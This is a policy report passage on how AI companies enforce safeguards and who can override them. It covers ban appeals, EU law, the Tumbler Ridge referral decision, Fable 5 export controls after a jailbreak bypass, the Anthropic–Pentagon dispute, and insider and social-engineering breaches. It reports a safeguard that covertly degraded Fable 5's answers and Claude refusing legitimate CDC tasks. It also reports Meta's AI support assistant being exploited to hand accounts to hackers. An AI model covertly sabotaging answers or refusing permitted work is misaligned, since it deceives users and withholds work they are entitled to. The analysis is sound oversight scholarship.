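Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for bans, appeals and reversals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide counts of child-safety reports and government data requests, but not of bans. The percentages below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

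| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

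In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans, so the share of bans reversed tripled. The number of appeals per hundred bans hardly changed, from 3.6 to 3.5, which means the increase came from appeals succeeding more often. The totals don't show whether Anthropic banned more innocent people, its reviewers became more accurate or more lenient, or a single fault produced thousands of mistaken bans.

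The older rows may also count different things. Until mid-2025, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. In its figures for the second half of 2025, it added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. This change can't explain the jump in 2026, because the listed grounds were the same in the last two periods.

Neither percentage is an error rate, because users did not appeal more than 96% of the bans in 2026. Assuming the reviewers were always right, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes if every unappealed ban was correct, and about 1.2 million if those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true number is probably lower than 1.2 million, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and someone who runs thousands of scripted accounts can open more instead. But some innocent users also give up, and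 reviewers sometimes uphold a wrongful ban or reverse a correct one.

Many of the bans may have nothing to do with dangerous requests. Anthropic can ban someone for opening an account from an unsupported country or for paying with a stolen card. If it reverses a location ban, it was wrong about where the user was, which is no evidence about its misuse classifiers. Separate figures for each reason for banning would be much more informative.

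The totals suggest that a company of this size could afford to pay people to read appeals. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 75 full-time staff for six months. Checking all 11.4 million bans at the same rate would take more than 2,000 staff over the same period.

Appeals work badly when one fault hits many accounts at once. In June 2026, rvarella asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Account Deactivated*, why the company was denying appeals after a bug had closed accounts. A respondent acknowledged that a "known issue" had deactivated some accounts incorrectly and told affected users to contact Support. A student wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that OpenAI had apologised to others banned in the same period and restored their accounts, but had not answered the student's own emails for days.

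These are users' reports, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for particular bans. If the reports are right, some reviewers were judging each case separately while colleagues already knew about the bug. A company that finds such a fault should search for everyone affected and reinstate them without waiting for an appeal. OpenAI seems to have done this for many users but missed some.

### Meta's move towards automated enforcement

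In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It said that in early tests the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

Meta also said that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) lists the final decision on these appeals among the tasks for Meta's expert teams.

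The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), drawing on a New York Times investigation, reported that Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed after Meta accused her of fraud and deception. Meta rejected the appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and messaged Meta employees, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have petitioned Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

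A Meta spokesman replied that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That fairly answers the charge that the new AI caused those bans, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed. A lower average error rate also doesn't show how many of the remaining errors Meta corrects.

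Users can't see who or what rejected their appeals, so it is hard to settle who is right about them. A Meta employee might make the final decision by confirming a recommendation in a few seconds. One user told the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, that an appeal "feels like a second automated step". In the same comment, posted in the Board's *Public Comments Portal*, the user admitted that they could not verify similar reports from other users.

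### Is an automated appeal an independent check?

An automated appeal, like a second human reviewer, is a useful check only if its mistakes differ from the first system's. Suppose a classifier wrongly bans 1,000 users, who all appeal to a second AI system that is right in 95% of ordinary cases. If the two systems' mistakes were unrelated, the second would restore 950 accounts. But these cases are unusual because the first system got them all wrong. If the second uses the same underlying model, reads the same messages and repeats 80% of the mistakes, it will restore only 200.

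A company therefore has to test an automated appeals system on bans it knows were wrong, with some correct bans mixed in, rather than rely on the system's general accuracy.

Replacing the second system with a person doesn't solve this if automation bias leads the person to repeat the classifier's mistakes. New evidence matters more than whether the reviewer is human. The recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account after entering job candidates' résumés needed a person or a system to check that the recruitment business was real, which would have helped much more than rereading the résumés. For a ban based on location, software that compares payment and login records might do better than a hurried employee.

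Even so, there are good reasons to involve a person before a permanent ban. A person can notice when a rule makes no sense in a particular case, and can explain the decision to someone about to lose years of work. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Oversight Board Public Comment*, recommend mandatory human review before a platform permanently bans an established account run by a human. They wrote for the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety.

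The recommendation covers only established accounts because one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, and careful review is expensive. Platforms may have to ban those accounts in bulk. The same distinction would suit AI companies. A customer who has paid for two years and uses Claude every day has a stronger claim to a reviewer's time than one of 10,000 accounts opened in the same minute. But this would leave genuine new users with less protection.

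### Safeguards that users could not see

People can't appeal against a safeguard if they don't know it has affected them. One of the safeguards on Fable 5 had this problem when Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. The company wanted to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to develop their own advanced AI. In the system card, a document on the model's safety, Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

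Users were notified when the cyber and biology safeguards switched them to a weaker model. With this safeguard, Fable 5 kept answering, but Anthropic made its answers less effective through methods such as altering the user's prompt and using "steering vectors", which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. According to Fortune, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

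Suppose a university researcher asked for help with code that trains a small model, and the safeguard mistook the request for part of a competitor's project. The researcher would receive plausible but poor code, and might spend days looking for their own mistake. They would have no reason to report a block to Anthropic. Anthropic would then lose the reports it relies on to find false positives, and might take the lack of complaints as a sign that the safeguard was working.

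Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the release. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the statement from the company's developer account. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. It had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could target it more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". It apologized and told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

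Anthropic's original reasoning had some merit, since attackers who know a request was blocked can keep rewording it. But a company can tell users that it has blocked something without revealing exactly what triggered the block, and honest users then at least know to try another tool. A claim of very few false positives is also hard to trust when the people affected cannot report them.

Users can now see when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and developers who use the model through their own software receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction remains, and *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended it partly on national security grounds, saying it did not want adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.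 Researchers whose requests are wrongly flagged can now report the mistake, but they still can't appeal.

### The EU's rules on complaints

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms a right to complain when a platform removes their content or suspends their account. Article 20(6) forbids platforms from deciding these complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. The European Commission enforces this rule against the largest platforms. In January 2026 it received a question about how it does so, which the European Parliament published as *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026).

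A user who is still unhappy can turn to an outside dispute body certified under Article 21. The body's decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith.

The reversal figures come from three main sources. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers complaints since the law took effect and early disputes. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own filings. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one dispute body that handles cases about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and several other platforms.

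| Who decided | Period | Cases | Platform's decision overturned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | To February 2026 | 165 million | 30% | European Commission |
| Largest platforms | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% | Maynard |
| Outside bodies | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
| Outside bodies | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% | Maynard |
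| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% | Appeals Centre Europe |

The 85.5% may mostly reflect platforms that didn't cooperate. If a platform fails to send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default, as it did in 72% of its decisions. Including defaults, users won 88% of their cases there, compared with 59% when staff could examine the content. Maynard doesn't say whether the 85.5% includes defaults, but its closeness to 88% suggests that it does.

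Cases about banned accounts, which most resemble disputes over an AI company's bans, went especially badly. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but got the evidence to decide fewer than 150 of them. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those it decided, well below its average for other disputes. The other users could win only by default, which may not restore their accounts. Decisions take 65 days on average, and the centre doesn't consistently learn whether platforms carry them out. An outside body reviewing AI bans would need the power to obtain the relevant conversations, along with strict rules to keep them private.

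Reversal rates also differ widely between companies. Maynard found that the retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions people complained about, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. A marketplace may remove a listing until the seller supplies a missing document, then restore it and count this as a reversal, so SHEIN probably isn't ten times worse at moderation. For the same reason, Anthropic's 10.6% reversal rate doesn't prove that it is more accurate than Facebook or less willing to reverse its decisions.

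Platforms suspended users about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025 for "manifestly unfounded complaints", and YouTube accounted for more than 90% of these suspensions. Some limit on complaints is reasonable, because pointless ones delay everyone else's. But a platform that wrongly rejects a complaint may also punish the person for making it.

### How far the DSA covers AI services

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

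The designation doesn't seem to create a new right of appeal. The complaint rules apply to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store users' content and spread it to the public. A custom version of ChatGPT that a user publishes in OpenAI's store fits that description well, but a private conversation doesn't. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

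The companies are vague about which decisions users can appeal under the law. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the Sora video tool, but says only that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the law, so someone banned from Claude may not know whether it covers their ban.

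### Data protection and the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may help where the DSA does not. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly agreed, but it must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

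This can apply to closed accounts. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud, because Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic role. Those drivers lost their source of income, and a freelancer who depends on an AI coding tool might make a similar argument, though a court could answer that other tools exist. A single refused prompt would almost certainly not be serious enough.

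The EU's AI Act refers to overrides most directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard, override or reverse the output. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. It now applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2028.

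High-risk uses include AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A classifier that detects misuse of a general chatbot doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Article 14 also concerns the people who oversee a system, and doesn't itself give an affected person an appeal.

The table shows how the three laws probably apply to typical decisions. It is a reading of the legislation, and courts may disagree with it.

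| Decision | DSA complaint rules | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes a custom GPT from its public store | Yes | Only if the decision is fully automated and the loss is serious | No |
| A provider bans a person who used only private chats | Unclear | Possibly, on the same conditions | No |
| A classifier blocks one prompt | Probably not | Almost certainly not | No |
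| A provider cuts off a company's developer account | Probably not | No, because the GDPR protects individuals | No |
| An employer uses AI to reject job applicants | No | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |

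## Decisions by company leaders and governments

Staff handle appeals, but company leaders or governments decide some disputes about safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI's leaders decided not to tell the police about a user who had described gun violence. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5, and for most of that year Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over limits on military use of Claude. These decision-makers had less direct knowledge of the evidence than the specialists, though they sometimes had a better claim to decide.

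### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The managers declined. The company concluded that the messages did not meet its threshold for contacting police, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

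On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school.

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister with four commitments. OpenAI would keep strengthening its criteria for police referrals, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, point users in distress to local help, and improve its detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

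O'Leary also said that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. It had begun working on them with outside experts "several months" earlier, before the shooting. If OpenAI was already using the new criteria by then, it could have rechecked accounts banned under the old ones and might have reported this user in time. O'Leary did not mention any such review.

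The employees who objected wanted a stricter response than a ban. Nobody outside the company could have appealed for one, because the people in danger didn't know the account existed.

The managers' decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The public knows about this account because its owner became a killer, but doesn't hear about users who had violent chats and attacked no one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 8,000 similar accounts, that four belong to future attackers, and that police would stop one of the four if warned. Reporting every account would prevent one attack and send police to nearly 8,000 people who were writing fiction, joking or venting. But if reviewers could pick out the 400 most worrying accounts, and these included two of the four attackers, preventing one attack would take only about 800 reports on average, assuming police stopped the same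 share of attackers.

Many people would accept 800 police enquiries to prevent a mass shooting, so a lower threshold is defensible without hindsight. It is unclear whether OpenAI's reviewers could pick out dangerous users this well. An outsider would need to know how often staff had urged a report, how often managers had refused, and what those users went on to do. O'Leary's letter contains none of these figures.

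Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, and in September people including teachers and students at the school filed 30 more (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Later that month, the province also sued OpenAI over its failure to alert the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). These accusations are unproven, and the facts about the 2025 decision come mainly from OpenAI's own letter and from journalists' sources.

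Whatever their outcome, the lawsuits give AI companies a strong reason to report more users. People who receive a needless police visit are much less likely to sue, and may never learn that an AI company reported them.

### The Fable 5 export controls

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, because of the bypass Amazon researchers had found. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred even Anthropic's non-citizen staff from the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

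Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem because they sort people by nationality, and an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5,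 Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that the government had no set process for such approvals.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the danger was small. Several less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. On this evidence, H in the break-even rule was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but government testers could repeat the comparison.

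Officials probably did not have these results on 12 June. A short suspension was defensible while they found out how much the bypass unlocked, because a broader bypass could have exposed Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. More than two weeks of controls is harder to justify if the only behaviour the bypass unlocked was already available elsewhere.

The bypass had unlocked what Anthropic described as routine defensive work that Fable 5's safeguards block only as a precaution. The new classifier blocked more legitimate work because ordinary coding and debugging can look very similar to this behaviour. A classifier strict enough to stop nearly all of it will also stop some harmless requests. A classifier aimed at something clearly malicious, such as a chain of exploits, would block fewer harmless requests because fewer of them resemble an attack.

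Anthropic has not published how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. The company lost business every day of the suspension, so it had good reason to accept a stricter classifier if that would bring the model back. Officials wanted to show that they had dealt with the bypass. The programmers who would face the extra blocks took no part in the talks.

Anthropic also observed that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is meant to fill this gap with four questions:

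- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

The June bypass would probably have scored low on the first question. A shared scale would make decisions like this one more predictable, but the companies writing it will have their own models rated on it, so governments should test it before relying on it. Anthropic has promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Officials who had tested a safeguard before release could better judge a report that someone had broken it.

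### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing laws were not written with AI-enabled surveillance in mind.

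The two limits were contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used its models, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the military would have broken its contract without having to override a safeguard.

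Automated safeguards played a smaller part. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, for example, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. The dispute was over false positives, and those involved seem to have settled it easily.

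The nearest thing to an override came up in a December 2025 meeting. According to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said that the military would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but Michael later described it as a demand for a role in approving operations. The Pentagon had a good reason to reject the idea, because an executive who took such a call would have little time and no independent way to check what the officer said.

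At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that other suppliers would never have "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not agree to these terms.

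Anthropic therefore claimed the final say over what it would sell, while the Pentagon claimed it over how to use what it bought. They could have resolved this by ending their business relationship, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Instead, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that it had no legal basis for this order. He also formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

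| | Federal trial court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | A 2018 supply chain security law |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone that could stop a product working, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
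| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The appeals court's account of the risk is the best argument for the Pentagon. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it, but it shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot use old versions forever. The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation abroad, although Amodei had assured officials that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. These tests should catch frequent refusals, but they could miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual operation.

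The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law meant deceptive acts, not a supplier's open refusal to drop a restriction. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define risk differently, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in late November. Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

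### Should authority rise to company leaders?

The three possible holders differ in roughly these ways:

| | Specialist staff | Company leaders | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Have read the messages or tested the model | Depend on summaries, but see the legal and business risks | May know about attackers, but often learn about safeguards from the companies |
| Accountability | Answer to managers, mostly out of public view | Answer to boards, customers and courts | Answer to voters, legislatures and courts, though judges often defer on national security |
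| Conflicts of interest | May overrate the dangers they specialise in, and depend on leaders for their jobs | Revenue, reputation and fear of lawsuits | Also buy AI, and may want to punish a critic |

The best argument for giving company leaders override authority is that some decisions are not mainly technical. A reviewer may be good at spotting threats, but how much privacy to give up for safety is a choice for the whole company, and somebody has to answer for it publicly. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, for example, sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. Leaders can also change a rule for everyone, as OpenAI did with its referral criteria.

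Rather than decide individual cases, leaders could set the criteria for contacting the police and let trained reviewers do so without asking permission. Leaders have time for only a few cases, and they hear about those from staff who may already disagree. A company that reports users can also lose the trust of customers who value privacy, although there is no evidence that this influenced the Tumbler Ridge decision.

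Letting any one reviewer report an account would have its own risk, because the most easily alarmed reviewer would effectively decide. Suppose that 12 reviewers see a harmless account and each has a 5% chance of wanting to report it. If their judgements are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one does. Requiring two to agree cuts the chance of a report to about 12%. This rule would miss some real threats that only one reviewer recognised, but a group of worried employees could still report an account without waiting for an executive's approval.

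### Should authority pass to governments?

Governments have a stronger claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. Nobody elected Altman or Amodei, and a company that refuses a dangerous request achieves little if a competitor accepts it, whereas a government can apply one rule to both. Governments may also know things about attackers that no company does, which is one reason for US officials to help review the top tier of Anthropic's exemptions.

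But accountability to voters did not protect Fable 5's users in other countries, because they could not vote. Courts can also be slow to correct a government's mistakes. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

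The Pentagon case also gives unusually clear evidence of a conflict of interest. Defence regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under the 2010 law. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over risk assessments for AI after a reorganisation. Michael called the company an unacceptable threat to national security, then emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found the two positions hard to reconcile.

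Governments can therefore be trusted more with override authority when the officials who assess a risk have no stake in the result. CAISI's testers came closer to meeting this condition in the Fable 5 case, since they examined the safeguards and were not trying to buy the model on better terms. But they worked for the same department as Lutnick, who had a political interest in how the dispute ended.

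A legislature could set in advance the limits on military use that the Pentagon and Anthropic tried to settle by contract. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep humans in charge of lethal force. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to write limits into the bill. Congress is far too slow to rule on individual users' requests, but a ban on some kinds of autonomous weapon wouldn't require case-by-case decisions. It would also bind suppliers that had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

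## Deception, bribery and favouritism

Anyone who can make exceptions attracts people who want exceptions they shouldn't get. This has happened at two social media companies and a cryptocurrency exchange, and it harmed their users. Staff at these companies could set aside a login check or a moderation rule for a particular person, or open the private records that such checks protect. Those powers are comparable to the powers of staff who review suspected AI misuse.

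### Deceived employees at Twitter

On 15 July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and other well-known people, along with those of several cryptocurrency firms. According to FX News Group's *Investigation into Twitter hack targeting crypto firms*, the hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the company's IT department, and got four of them to reveal their login details. They then used the stolen accounts to ask followers for bitcoin, promising to send back double. The National Law Review's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Report on Recent Twitter Hack* (2020) reports that they took over $118,000 and that a 17-year-old led the attack.

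The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and found that the hackers had reached internal tools that could take over any user's account, IT World Canada reported. Being careful and using a strong password therefore probably gave users little extra protection.

The hackers wanted money and got fairly little. With the same access, someone could have published false statements in the name of a politician or a large company. The department released its findings less than a month before a US presidential election, and its head, Linda Lacewell, cited the election as a reason for closer regulation.

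Hinshaw's *NYS DFS Publishes its Investigative Report of the Twitter Hack* (2020) lists the weaknesses the department found, including a lack of leadership, vulnerability to social engineering and a failure to adapt to remote work during the pandemic. Employees working from home can't check a caller's story with the IT desk in person.

The department proposed designating large social media companies as "systemically important" and giving them a dedicated cybersecurity regulator, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A regulator might have noticed the weakness earlier. Requiring two employees to approve each account change might not have been enough, since the hackers deceived four. A physical security key, like those OpenAI requires for individual Daybreak accounts, would have been a better defence, because an employee cannot read one out over the phone.

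### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

A security key protects much less when the employee is working with the thief. In May 2025 Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid a small group of its overseas support agents to copy customer records (Coinbase, 2025). The theft affected tens of thousands of customers, according to Weiss and Roberts (2025).

SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase suffers data breach, exposing customer information to hackers* (2025) reported that the thieves got names, contact details, images of identity documents and parts of Social Security numbers. They did not get passwords, private keys or funds. Criminals then used the records to deceive customers, and Coinbase promised to repay those who had sent money. The company expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals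 Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025).

AI companies collect similar material, including passports and client contracts, when they vet people for exemptions. A bribed reviewer could approve an impostor or sell those documents to someone who would use them in another application.

White notes in a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry that the agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. The criminals demanded a ransom of $20 million, more than 4,000 times the agents' annual pay. Higher wages might make agents harder to bribe, but no company can pay support staff enough to outbid a criminal who expects to make millions.

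Paganini (2025) reports in *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* that Coinbase had detected improper access in earlier months, dismissed the staff responsible and increased its fraud monitoring. So monitoring caught at least some of the culprits, but too late to keep the records secret. Outside researchers had also warned for months that scammers seemed to have private Coinbase data. Such warnings are valuable because agents also open customers' files in their ordinary work, so a corrupt agent's activity can look normal.

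Accounts differ on how the data left the company. Coinbase says the agents copied it, while SecurityInfoWatch reported that the criminals bought the agents' logins and took the data themselves. Stricter sign-in rules could hinder a criminal who uses a bought login, but not an agent who copies records during a normal shift.

Coinbase refused to pay the ransom and instead offered $20 million for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It also said it had strengthened its controls. It is unclear whether either step has deterred further bribery.

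### Account takeovers through Meta's AI support

Software doesn't take bribes, but it can still give an account to the wrong person. In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI assistant that could reset passwords and "resolve account issues from start to finish". The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* explained that Meta designed the assistant to replace human support agents in routine account recovery.

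Within weeks, hackers were using Instagram's AI-assisted recovery system to take over other people's accounts. The Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 affected people and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. SecurityWeek reported that the true number may be lower, because the real owners may have requested some of the password resets Meta counted.

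The hackers could read users' direct messages and take over linked accounts, according to This Week in Security. They seized a dormant Obama White House profile and the account of a senior member of the US Space Force, and reportedly sold many prominent accounts.

Meta denies that the AI tool was at fault. Devitt (2026), in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*, quotes a company lawyer who wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a separate bug. The Next Web described the flaw as part of the assistant. If Meta is right, the hackers benefited from a faulty check around the AI more than they persuaded the AI itself. Either way, Meta had let software hand over accounts without reliable proof of who was asking.

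A human agent who believes a false story can help only one caller at a time, and the next agent may be more suspicious. An automated system can repeat its mistake for everyone who discovers it. Some criminals shared videos and instructions, which probably attracted more attackers. In the break-even rule, that would raise both the share of requests that are misuse and the chance that misuse succeeds.

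A Meta spokesman soon said the company had fixed the problem, but the next day more users reported losing their accounts. Meta said in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, that it had secured all the accounts.

Paganini reports in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* that, according to the attackers, the attack largely failed against accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. The claim is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from Meta's total because the company counted only accounts without that protection.

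Account recovery is hard to secure because an honest user who has lost a password looks much like a thief who never had it. An AI company has the same problem when a banned user says that a hacker misused their account. Restoring the account too readily may let the hacker back in, but being too strict locks out the real owner, as Meta did with Athenia Rodney.

### Gentler enforcement for prominent Facebook users

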